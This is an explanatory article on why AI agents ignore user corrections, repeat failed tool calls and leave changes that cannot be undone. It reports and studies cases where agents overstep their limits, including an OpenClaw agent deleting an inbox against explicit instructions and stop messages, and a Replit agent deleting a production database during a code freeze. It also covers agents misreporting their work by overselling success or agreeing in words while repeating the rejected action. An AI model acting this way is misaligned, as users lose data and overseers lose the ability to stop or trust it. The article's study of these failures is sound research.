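# When AI agents ignore corrections, repeat failed actions and cannot undo them

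## What goes wrong when an AI agent fails to recover?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools over several steps. A tool can be anything that software can run at the model's request, such as a web search, a shell command, a file edit or a write to a customer database. A chatbot's mistake usually just puts a wrong sentence on a screen, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have changed a file or sent an email. The harm then depends largely on whether the agent changes course and whether anyone can undo what it did.

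Recovery can fail in three ways. *Plow-through* means the agent continues on the same course after a user has corrected it or tried to stop it. In a *repetition loop*, the agent keeps taking identical or equivalent actions without advancing the task. *Missing rollback* means the agent has changed something and nobody can return the system to its earlier state, because no saved copy or reversing operation exists. The three often occur together and can look like a single problem to the user, but some arise in the model and others in the software around it.

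### The agent loop

The model itself runs nothing. It takes in text and produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model reads before each step: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
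2. The model writes either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a function, a command or an API (an interface between programs).
3. The harness runs the call, or hands it to the tool that does, and collects the result.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call. Bolin mentions that the model could make hundreds of calls between a user's message and the reply. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the developer kit behind Claude Code, which by default doesn't limit round trips or cost, though developers can set limits on both.

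The model receives everything that happens as text in one growing record. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. A failed call therefore stays in the prompt until the harness condenses the history to save space. The full record of an agent's steps on a task is called its trajectory. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at Meta, represents the trajectory as a sequence of user messages, model messages, actions and observations. It models the next action as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on this sequence, the original request, any new user message, and background such as the tool descriptions. A user's correction is one of these inputs, and it does not remove the original request from the context.

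Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool's failure reaches the model only as text in its history. They call the first request to the model that includes the failed result the *decision step*, because the model then chooses its next action.

When a permission check blocks a tool call in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach is sensible if the person objected to the method, but if they objected to the goal, the agent is starting to ignore their correction.

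### One wrong edit

In an invented example, a support worker asks an agent to change the phone number of Maria Lindt, a customer in Basel. The search tool returns two customers with that name, record 2081 in Bern and record 2093 in Basel. The agent puts the new number in record 2081, the wrong one. The database makes the change and returns "ok", and the agent reports that the job is done.

So far this is an ordinary mistake by the model, which picked the wrong record from a search result that included the right one. A harness that required approval before every write might have caught it. Nobody has noticed the mistake yet, so no attempt at recovery has failed.

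The user now writes that this is the wrong Maria Lindt and asks for the old number back. That is plainly a correction, but corrections need to be distinguished from neutral remarks, since an agent that carries on after a neutral remark has not ignored a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts four reactions as pushback: the user says the agent got something wrong and wants it fixed, refuses or reverts what it did, stops it before it has finished, or changes the approach because of what it did. Giving the next instruction does not count, and neither does adding information that the agent could not have had. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' interactions with coding agents, a user asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent start on shell installation commands, interrupted it and repeated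 the request word for word.

In the invented case, the agent apologises and sends the same edit to record 2081 again, which is plow-through. The user cannot tell which part of the system failed, because they cannot see whether their objection was in the context when the model wrote the call. The model may have had the objection and failed to act on it, or the harness may still have been holding the message in a queue. In Anthropic's kit, for example, a message that is still waiting when the agent reaches its limit on round trips does not enter the last model call and starts a new turn afterwards.

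Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found a similar split among 695 publicly reported incidents. When the user took part in every exchange, the objection typically reached the system, but the behaviour continued or got worse. When the system worked more on its own, the typical incident was a stop command that had no effect on a process already running. The collection is good evidence that both forms occur. However, it includes chatbots and voice assistants as well as tool-using agents, and incident reports seldom record the interaction in detail, so it is weak evidence about which component was to blame in a given case.

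"Plow-through" is a descriptive label, and researchers classify the behaviour under several other names, none of which matches it exactly. Nanda and colleagues count failing to incorporate user feedback as "did not follow instructions", a category that also includes ignoring constraints in the original request. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, identified 23 categories of failure from Reddit posts by agent users. At least three cover part of plow-through: "instruction violation", "environment adaptation failure" (the agent keeps to a plan that events have invalidated) and "under-escalation" (it takes a consequential step without asking). Wang and colleagues use "intervention or handoff failure", which also includes failed transfers to a human. The percentage reported for any of these categories therefore doesn't measure how often plow-through occurs.

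In the example of record 2081, the agent's first edit raised the record's version number from 7 to 8. Its second call still specifies version 7, so the database returns an error giving the current version. The model repeats the call, gets the same error, and repeats the call again. This is now a repetition loop, which Nanda and colleagues say is often indicated by three or more of the same or similar calls in a row. Mittal and colleagues use a broader category, "unbounded or idle execution", for agents that keep consuming time or money without progress, whether or not they repeat actions. Here the model kept writing a call that could not succeed, even though the reason was in its context, and the harness ran every copy because it had no check for repeats.

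The error happened to block an edit that the user had just rejected. If the model had recovered from the error correctly, by rereading the record and sending version 8, the edit would have gone through. An agent can be good at recovering from tool errors but bad at obeying corrections, or the reverse.

Suppose the agent finally stops, but the user still wants the old number back. The search results listed only names and cities, so the number never entered the context. The update tool overwrote the field and returned only "ok", and the database keeps no history. The fault at this step lies with the tool and the database, and the number was lost at the first edit, before the user had objected to anything. A checkpoint (a saved state to restore from) would have made the number recoverable, and so would an instruction in the harness to read a field before overwriting it. Without either, even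 a very good model can only say truthfully that the number is lost and suggest who might still have it.

The agent could still finish the task by putting the new number into record 2093, but the record for the Maria Lindt in Bern would still contain someone else's phone number. Repair means removing the effect of an error, which is separate from finishing what the user asked for. A test that checks only whether record 2093 is right will miss the wrong number in the Bern record.

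Wang and colleagues call this last failure "no effective repair". They argue more broadly that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how someone has deployed the agent, not only on the underlying model. The example supports their claim about undoing, because the same model would have made the same wrong edit in a database that kept old values, but someone could have fixed it in a minute. The repeated call is harder to attribute to the model or the deployment, because either a better model or a better harness would have prevented it from running.

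### When trying again is right

Tools fail for many reasons, and some failures call for exactly the behaviour that looks foolish in the example, so agents should not simply give up sooner. Woo and colleagues sort tool errors into four kinds by what the agent should do next.

| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A data service returns HTTP 503, a sign that it is temporarily unavailable | Retry the same call, if repeating it is safe |
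| Fixable | An edit fails because a required piece of text is empty | Change the call in the way the error indicates |
| Unrecoverable | A service returns HTTP 403 because the agent lacks the necessary access token | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a command ends with an error code | Depends on context: another path, another command, or a report to the user |

The proviso in the first row matters because a timeout does not prove that the operation failed. The service may have completed the work and only the reply was lost. Repeating a search does little harm, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice unless the operation is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. The right response therefore depends on the tool as well as the error, and the error text may not show whether a retry is safe.

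No general rule covers the errors in the last row. A missing-file error may mean that the path contains a typo, that a step has not run yet, or that somebody deleted the file on purpose. Woo and colleagues built a system that adds a sentence of guidance to failed calls, but they leave these errors without any.

By this scheme, the version conflict on record 2081 was fixable, and making three identical calls was the wrong response. The same three calls might have been right if the service had been briefly down. Repeating a call is therefore not always a mistake, and some models do it too little. When Woo and colleagues gave models a tool message containing a transient error and added no comment, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. These are small models in constructed scenarios, so the figures are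 weak evidence about large commercial models, but they do show that a harness that only discourages repetition would make some agents worse. Users also complain about too little persistence as well as too much. The categories of complaint in Mittal and colleagues' work include agents that hand work back before it is done and agents that ask for permission they do not need.

Users' corrections are sometimes wrong, and Mittal and colleagues also list "agreement bias", in which the agent yields to the user against the evidence. But an agent that has good reason to disagree can say so in a message and wait, whereas in a plow-through it keeps acting.

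### Repairing a sentence and repairing an action

In conversation analysis, the close study of how talk is organised, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) described an "organization of repair" that deals with recurrent problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. Their paper, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, used "repair" rather than "correction" because the trouble need not involve an error, as Schegloff later explained in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*. A listener may simply have missed a word. They distinguished starting a repair from completing it, so one person can flag the trouble and another can resolve it. They found that self-repair strongly predominates, meaning that the speaker who produced the trouble usually fixes it too. "Preference" in the title is a technical term for how turns and sequences are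 organised, not for what the participants want.

Conversations with language models already strain this arrangement. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled the turns in two sets of chat logs with OpenAI models and found that 18% of the human turns were repairs, meaning that the person directly corrected a misunderstanding. The figure was 3% in dialogues where a human played the assistant. The researchers say that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks differed between the datasets, and this may explain part of the gap. Problems also tended to persist. In one of the sets of chat logs, the probability that a user's turn was a repair, a rewording or a restart was 0.12, but it rose to 0.30 when the user's previous turn had also been one of these.

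Still, in a chat the repair can succeed within the conversation. If the model answers in Python and the user wanted JavaScript, a second answer in JavaScript fixes the problem, and the first does no harm. When an agent has acted, Wang and colleagues observe, the action itself needs repair, and undoing it is possible only if whatever that requires still exists and is within reach. An apology can be enough between two speakers, but it does not change record 2081. The agent may also keep acting while the user is typing the objection, making the problem worse during the repair.

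The people affected may not be in the conversation either. The Maria Lindt in Bern cannot correct an agent she has never heard of. Wang and colleagues report a real case in which an agent trying out a booking system took another member off a waitlist and could not restore the place. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend "shared repair", which divides the burden of recovery between agent and user and gives users ways to steer the agent and correct its interpretation. That suits misunderstandings well, but once the agent has overwritten a value, even a user and agent who understand each other cannot restore it unless the tool's developer provided a way.

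## Why does an agent carry on after a user corrects it?

When the agent in the invented example sends the rejected edit to record 2081 again, it seems to be ignoring the user. At least five different faults look the same to the user.

A log can usually tell these apart, provided it records what the model received at each step and not only what the user typed.

| Fault | What the log shows | Where to look first |
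|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | The objection is missing from the model's input when it writes the next call | Harness |
| Outweighed | The objection is there in full, and the next call goes against it | Model |
| Lost in shortening | The objection is there early on, and gone or vague after the harness condenses the history | Harness, and whichever model wrote the summary |
| Agreement in words only | The reply accepts the objection, and the next call is unchanged | Model |
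| Later reversal | The next calls follow the objection, and later ones undo the fix | Either |

The rows overlap, since a model that apologizes and then repeats the same call has also received a correction and not followed it. That case deserves its own row because the apology gives the user the impression that there is no need to step in.

### Messages that wait their turn

A model reads new text only when the harness queries it, so a correction typed in the middle of a tool call has to wait. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. The *Command queue* page of its current documentation describes four settings for a message that arrives while the agent is working. In *steer* mode, the default, the harness adds the message to the running task before the model's next decision. In *followup* mode, the message waits until the task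 ends, then starts a new turn. In *collect* mode, messages also wait, but the harness combines them into one turn. Only *interrupt* mode aborts the task.

Even steering can come too late, because tools that are already running normally finish first. If the model has requested several calls to run in sequence, the harness can skip those that have not started, but it never skips calls in a parallel batch. An agent that has requested ten deletions in parallel will therefore carry out all ten before the model receives the correction. A single shell command that deletes a thousand files counts as one running tool, so it will normally finish too.

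A queue can lose messages as well as delay them. By default, OpenClaw holds up to 20 messages per session and replaces the oldest with short summaries when more arrive, so a correction sent early in a long burst can lose its exact wording. Other settings discard the oldest messages or refuse the newest.

Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes a similar choice for the company's coding agent. Steering is again the default, and queueing holds a message until the active turn has finished. Queueing suits a user who wants to add the next task, but it is the wrong setting for a correction because the agent first completes the work that the user objects to.

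A better model would not fix any of this. Wang and colleagues took a related view in sorting their 695 incidents. They separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the user could have done different things in each case.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, posted that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete from her real inbox, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, and it carried on.

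Willison (2026) reproduced her post on his blog and described her screenshot. In the screenshot, the agent announces a command to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on its keep list, while she asks what is going on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed the processes.

The agent broke a restriction that Yue had set before it started, then ignored her messages telling it to stop. These two failures probably have different causes.

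The agent probably broke the restriction because of *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email the agent opens takes up some of it. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older material with a summary. If the summary keeps "clean up this inbox" but drops "don't action until I tell you to", the model has a clear task and no reason to wait. Yue said that the agent lost her original instruction in the real inbox. The weeks of success fit this explanation, because a small test inbox may never have filled the window. But the diagnosis in Tom's Hardware comes from people commenting on her post, and nobody has published the agent's log. A single case is also weak evidence of how often compaction removes a user's restriction.

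Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. This keeps the rule in the model's context, but the model could still break it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze and afterwards described the freeze as active, so an agent can evidently break a restriction it can still state.

The failed stop messages show the difference between a stop sent as text and one that the harness enforces. A stop sent as text is another input to the model, and it works only if the model receives it, treats it as applying to the current task, and writes no further tool calls. If the model does write another call, the harness will run it. An enforced stop works regardless of what the model writes, because the harness itself recognises a command, a button press or a fixed phrase, aborts the run and makes no more calls.

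OpenClaw has both kinds, and the user's wording decides which one applies. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" is hard-coded. Version 2026.2.24, released after her post, added more phrases to the list, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact words "do not do that", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase must still be the whole message, so that an ordinary request such as "stop the newsletters from reaching my inbox" doesn't kill the agent. But somebody watching their email disappear may well type a longer sentence, which goes to the model as text.

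The additions suggest that earlier versions passed some obvious stop messages to the model as ordinary text. Her messages may also have sat in the queue. A copy of older documentation in openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, lists *collect* as the default setting, which would have held them until the deletions were over. The version and setting she used are not public, and the model may have read her messages and carried on. Whichever explanation is right, killing the processes worked because tool calls can't run without the harness.

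An enforced stop has limits too. It has to cover queued work as well as running work, or the next message in the queue could start the agent again. This is why OpenClaw now cancels queued turns before it aborts the active one. Stopping the agent also doesn't restore anything it has already deleted.

### Corrections that the model reads and does not follow

To test what a model does with a correction, a study has to make sure the model receives it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) did this using questions with known answers. A "solver" model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes feedback. The solver then tries again, for up to ten rounds, with the question and all earlier answers and feedback in its prompt. GPT-4.1 mini sees the correct answer, and a worked solution where one exists. It is told not to reveal the answer,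 and a filter masks the answer if it does.

The solvers were three open-weight Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking). The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia and multiplying five-digit numbers.

Accuracy after round *k* is the share of all problems that the solver has got right by then:

Acc*ₖ* = problems solved by round *k* / all problems

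The solver retries only the questions it got wrong, so this number can never fall. Jiang and colleagues compare it with a *target accuracy*, the accuracy an ideal model would reach if it incorporated all the feedback it received. The target can be below 100% because feedback is sometimes faulty, even when its writer has seen the answer. Using this target avoids penalizing the solver for bad feedback.

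Every solver levelled off below the target, with most of the improvement coming in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models were still 15 to 25% short of the target on AIME and 3 to 8% short on GPQA. The solvers used some of the information in the feedback, but not all of it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answer as wrong.

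The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that the two Claude variants had still not solved after ten rounds. The largest category in every task they sorted was "feedback resistance", in which the solver failed to incorporate clear, accurate feedback. Its share of these errors ranged from 62.8% (MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, with extended thinking) to 100% (AIME, with and without extended thinking). Most of the rest came from poor feedback. Human annotators checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

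These percentages cover only the problems still unsolved after ten attempts, so they don't mean that Claude 3.7 ignored 62.8% of corrections. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 100% is based on a handful of failures. "Resistance" also doesn't fit some of these failures well, because a solver that is told where its derivation went wrong may accept the point and still be unable to do the mathematics. In one task the models had to multiply by the rules of hexadecimal (base-16) arithmetic, and none got above 20%, which looks at least partly like a lack of skill. Putting an old phone number back takes almost no skill, so an agent that fails to do it after a clear correction is a better example of resistance than most of those in the study.

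The study leaves the cause open. The solver's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would improve, and neither did the number of reasoning steps a problem needed or how familiar its subject was likely to be from training. Different models got stuck on different questions. One observation does point to the pull of earlier context: on multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already marked as wrong. Making the output more random barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, although on a multiple-choice test this raises the odds of a right answer even for a model that ignores the feedback completely. Every prompt in the main experiments contained the solver's own wrong answers, so these experiments can't show how much those answers were to blame. (A similar pull may be at work when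 agents copy their own failed calls.)

All five solvers are several generations old. A newer test, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), is a different experiment and includes a comparison that *Feedback Friction* lacks. In it, a large and a small model try to improve a flawed response, once with feedback and once without. The test uses 2,000 artificial cases, in which the researchers corrupted a response on purpose, and 1,000 natural ones.

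| Issues resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, artificial cases | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Large model, natural cases | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, artificial cases | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Small model, natural cases | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every row, but even with it the larger model left 11% of the natural issues unresolved. The paper concludes that small models benefit far more. That is true in percentage points, but the small model also had much more left to fix. Without feedback, it left 74% of the natural issues unresolved, compared with 30% for the large model. Feedback cut the small model's share by 27 points, or 36%, and the large model's by 19 points, or 63%. By that measure the larger model used the feedback better, which is some reason to expect newer and stronger models to ignore fewer corrections than the solvers of 2025.

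Both studies test a model rewriting an answer, not an agent partway through a task. The direct evidence on agents is mostly single cases. In one *SWE-chat* session, which a rating model scored 10 out of 100, a coding agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation parameter while the user corrected it. The agent never checked its assumption about what the parameter did. It may have failed more because it misunderstood the code than because the old context outweighed the correction, and telling it only that it was wrong would not have fixed that misunderstanding.

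### Agreement in words only

After an agent apologizes for an edit, the harness can still run the same edit again, because the reply to the user and the tool call are separate pieces of text and the basic agent loop doesn't compare them.

Chat models often gave such assurances before agents became common. Shaikh and colleagues counted acknowledgements in their chat logs, such as "I understand" or a restatement of the request, and found that the models overused them, which gave users a false sense of being understood. The models asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, while users had to clarify the models' output in 6% of theirs. These were older models without tools, so the logs are evidence of a habit of agreeing but not of what an agent does after it agrees.

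In one *SWE-chat* session, the agent reports a successful fix and the user replies with a screenshot showing that the feature is still broken. The paper also cites work by the Transluce Docent Team, who found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. This suggests that an agent's own report is a poor way to check whether it has complied with a correction. The 1.8% is not the rate of false agreement, however, because agents can also oversell their success when the user hasn't corrected them.

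Yue's agent told her afterwards that she had the "right to be upset", explained what had happened and promised to make her request a permanent rule. The explanation is weak evidence about the cause because it was just more generated text. She could, however, check for the rule by opening MEMORY.md.

### Fixes that do not last

An agent can also comply with a correction and later reverse it. Suppose it restores the old number in record 2081 and goes on to other work. The original request to change Maria Lindt's phone number is still in its context, and the agent checks the result against that request before it finishes. Nobody rewrote the request to include the correction, so the agent treats the old number as an error and changes it again.

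The best evidence of this pattern comes from language models correcting one another. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters debate questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields over several rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. They found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9%. These include corrections that the group ignored and repairs that it later abandoned, when further discussion led the agents away from a right answer or useful evidence that was available to them.

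The 94.9% is less striking given that a debate that ends wrongly has, almost by definition, failed to correct something. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, so the successful groups did not simply reason better. But failures of recovery appeared in only 37% of the successful debates, and a wrong framing persisted after correction in 8% of them, compared with 60% of the failed ones.

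Agreeing too early made groups of agents more likely to ignore later corrections. Groups that had done so ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, about 1.6 times the baseline for debates at the same stage. Changing the number of agents, their roles or their hierarchy had no statistically detectable effect on how often they ignored corrections.

These rates do not apply to users' corrections, because a user can give instructions and a peer in a debate has no authority over the others. The mechanism may still be the same, since in both settings the correction is one passage in a growing text, and the rest of that text supports the original approach.

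### Pushback in real coding sessions

There is better data on how often users have to correct an agent at all. *SWE-chat*, first released in April 2026, collects sessions from open-source developers who opted into a logging tool called Entire. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

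The researchers count an *interruption* when the user halts the agent during its turn. They sort the prompts that follow a finished turn into ordinary continuation and three kinds of pushback:

- A *correction* redirects the agent, supplies missing information or changes the requirements ("you changed the wrong file").
- A *rejection* refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead ("undo that").
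- A *failure report* tells the agent that its output doesn't work ("it's still crashing").

In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back on another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The 45.7% figure, which combines three kinds of pushback, is rough because a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the labels. On 100 hand-labelled prompts, it told pushback from continuation correctly 79% of the time. It was also told to count "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction, so some of the pushback comes from users who changed their minds about work the agent had done as asked.

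*SWE-chat* does not count how often agents followed the user's pushback in their next actions, so it does not show that agents ignore half of what users want. The indirect evidence is mixed. A rating model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, so most users seem to make some progress in the end. Agents overwrote 8.1% of the code they had produced, typically after the user had pushed back and asked for a new version. Users deleted a further 29.8% themselves. Some of those deletions may come from users who found it quicker to fix the code than to explain the problem again, but the data cannot show how many.

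*SWE-chat* is probably missing the worst sessions, because the tool never commits the log if a user gives up and throws the work away.

In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last call was the one that ends its planning phase, although that call makes up only 0.1% of calls overall. Many users evidently read the plan and interrupt before the agent has edited anything, so there is nothing to repair. The agents gave users few other opportunities to step in, since Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

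Two benchmarks now use these sessions to test agents with a user who intervenes. SWE-Together turns the sessions into coding tasks that an agent can run, with a simulated user based on the original conversation. SWE-INTERACT also bases its simulated user on the sessions. Such benchmarks can give many agents the same correction at the same point in a task, so they can measure what is missing from the logs. The results apply to real users only to the extent that the simulated users object when a person would, and as vaguely.

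### When the user is wrong

An agent that accepts every correction would score perfectly on a test containing only valid corrections, but it would make mistakes whenever the user was wrong. In the invented case, suppose the user misreads the screen and insists that record 2093 belongs to the Maria Lindt in Bern. An agent that accepts this would edit the wrong customer's record again, this time at the user's instruction.

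This failure also occurred in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied. Models with the right answer dropped it under pressure from a wrong majority, and groups of seven agents suppressed correct minority answers more often than groups of three. Better evidence helped far more than bigger groups. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents look things up cut the share of failed debates from 74.6% to 36.4%. This suggests that an agent with tools can check a correction instead of just yielding to it or resisting it. Rereading record 2093 takes one call and would show that the customer lives in Basel.

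Checking can settle only questions of fact. Some corrections are decisions, such as "put the old number back" or "leave this file alone", and these don't depend on the user being right about a fact. The agent can object, but the user has the right to change the record.

The clearest case for deferring to the user is a request to stop, because obeying a needless one usually wastes a few minutes, while ignoring a justified one can leave the user with an emptied inbox. The exception is when the agent is partway through a change that is worse half-done than finished, such as moving data from one system to another. Even then, the harness can halt the agent and let the user decide whether to resume.

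### What a fair test of responsiveness needs

A fair test has to confirm from the model's actual input that the correction arrived. Otherwise, the result reflects both the model and the message queue, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. *Feedback Friction* meets this condition by design. A benchmark that runs a complete agent has to log the input and report how the harness handles messages that arrive during a turn.

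The test also needs runs in which nobody corrects the agent. In the 2026 comparison, the large model resolved 70% of the natural issues without being told about them, so a success rate of 89% with feedback is weak evidence of responsiveness unless it is compared with that 70%. The test should also include wrong corrections and neutral remarks that call for no change. The results then give separate rates for how often the agent changes course after a valid correction, after a wrong one, and after none. A responsive agent changes course often in the first case and rarely in the other two. A single score could hide the fact that an agent accepts every correction, right or wrong.

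The scoring should be based on what the agent did and the state it left behind, not on its reply. It should distinguish an agent that tried to comply but lacked the skill from one that never tried, because the word "resistance" covers both. The task must also continue well beyond the correction, ideally until after the harness has condensed the history, since a test that ends at the next action will count every short-lived fix as a success.

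A test of interruptions should count how many more actions of the rejected kind the agent completes after the user sends a stop message. The test should send these messages at awkward moments, such as while a batch of actions is running in parallel. Some should use the exact phrase that the harness recognises, and others should be worded as a worried person would write them.

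## Why does an agent repeat an action that has just failed?

In the invented example, the agent resends an edit that has just failed because of an outdated version number. The model seems not to have understood the error, and if so, a clearer message or a better model should help. But the model may also repeat the call because the failed one is in its context. The harness puts an exact copy there just before asking for the next call, and language models tend to continue a text in its existing pattern. The record of a failure could therefore make the same call more likely even if the model reads the error correctly.

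*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the two effects separately. It tested small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, so its numbers cannot be assumed to hold for the large commercial models behind many agents. But the experiment tests the cause more directly than counting loops would, because it compares the failed call's probability before and after the failure is recorded.

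### Corrective gain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a call's tokens gives the probability that the model will write that exact call. Gumaan compares this probability at two moments: before the attempt, and after the harness has added the call and its error to the context. The difference in logarithms is the *corrective gain*:

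G = log p(failed call, before the attempt) − log p(same call, after the failure is on record)

If G is positive, the record has made the failed call less likely, which is what a harness developer wants. A negative G means the record has made the call more likely, which Gumaan calls *feedback inversion*.

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*. A difference of 1 nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. Suppose a call has three tokens, and the model at first gives each a probability of 0.3. The whole call has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. After the failure, each token has a probability of 0.84, so the call's probability rises to 0.593, about 22 times what it was. G is ln 0.027 − ln 0.593 = −3.09 nats, or −1.03 nats per token.

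To split G into two parts, Gumaan also scored the call after a history in which the same call gets the reply "Call recorded", which does not show whether the call succeeded.

- The *copying term* is log p(call, after the neutral reply) − log p(call, before the attempt). It captures the effect of having the call in the context at all.
- The *meaning term* is log p(call, after the error) − log p(call, after the neutral reply). It captures what the error message adds.

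The two terms add up to −G. A model that used the error well would have a strongly negative meaning term that outweighed any copying.

### What the record of a failure does

Gumaan tested three SmolLM2 models and one each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The main setting was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan made each failing call by breaking a correct one in a fixed way, such as misspelling the tool's name, dropping a required argument, or writing "September 19, 2026" where the tool expects 2026-09-19. This made the comparison between models fairer because they all faced the same kinds of mistake, but the models did not make those mistakes themselves.

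The second setting was program repair, which covered only three of the six models. The action was a whole Python function with one error in it, and the feedback came from the real Python interpreter.

G was negative for every model in both settings, and in at least 90% of the individual tool-calling cases. It averaged −17.4 nats per tool call. The average was much further below zero for programs, which have many more tokens, but per token it was about −1 nat in both settings. Any exact string as long as a tool call starts with a tiny probability, so 17.4 nats, a factor of about 35 million, is less dramatic than it sounds.

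Two other measures are easier to interpret. For the first, Gumaan took four candidate calls at each step (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones) and measured the failed call's share of their combined probability. That share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The second uses *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Greedy decoding reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

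The 19% overall rate varied widely by model. It was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5 and zero for Qwen3 and Llama. So in half of the models, the record made the failed call much more likely, but the model rarely or never produced it next.

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls, or 14.5 of the 17.4 nats. The meaning term supplied the other 2.8 nats, also pushing towards repetition. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message usually names the tool and the argument again, which gives the model more of the same text to copy. In program repair the meaning term was slightly negative, so the interpreter's message discouraged the faulty program a little. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning term subtracted 0.7 nats, while copying added 71. These models evidently use some of the information in an error message, but its effect is far too small to offset the copying.

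Copying also raised the probability of the correct call, which often differs from the failed call by a single argument. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed call.

Gumaan connects this to *induction heads*, components of a language model that find an earlier stretch of text similar to the current one and predict that the same text will follow. In the invented example, once the model has written the name of the update tool and the record number 2081, it can copy the rest from its earlier call, including version 7. The error message contains the number 8, but in a sentence rather than a call.

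Changing either the model or the harness could reduce the repetition, because the model tends to copy and the harness supplies the text it copies. Gumaan therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the problem lies in the harness and not in the model's grasp of errors, though the harness is much easier to change.

### Changing the message or removing the call

If copying is the cause, removing the failed call from the history should reduce repetition much more than rewording the error. Gumaan tested this by changing only how the harness writes the failure into the history. The table gives averages for SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. In these two models, the standard record had raised the log-probability of the failed call by about 18.9 nats.

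| Change to the standard record | Effect on the log-probability of repeating the call |
|---|---|
| Shorten the error to its category | −0.28 nats (could be chance) |
| Add the tool's expected arguments and a hint | −0.20 nats (could be chance) |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 nats (could be chance) |
| Put the failure earlier in the history | −0.88 nats |
| Quote the failed call again in the error | +0.71 nats |
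| Record the same failure twice | +3.33 nats |
| Record the same failure three times | +4.03 nats |
| Record a different wrong call instead | −13.71 nats |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | −16.37 nats |
| Replace the call with a bare note that an attempt failed | −18.62 nats |

The hint in the second row made no measurable difference to the chance of a repeat, even though it named the argument that the model should have used. Quoting the call a second time made a repeat more likely, though nearly all of that increase came from the smaller model. The rows for two and three failures suggest that a loop is hard to leave because each failed attempt adds another copy of the call, which makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

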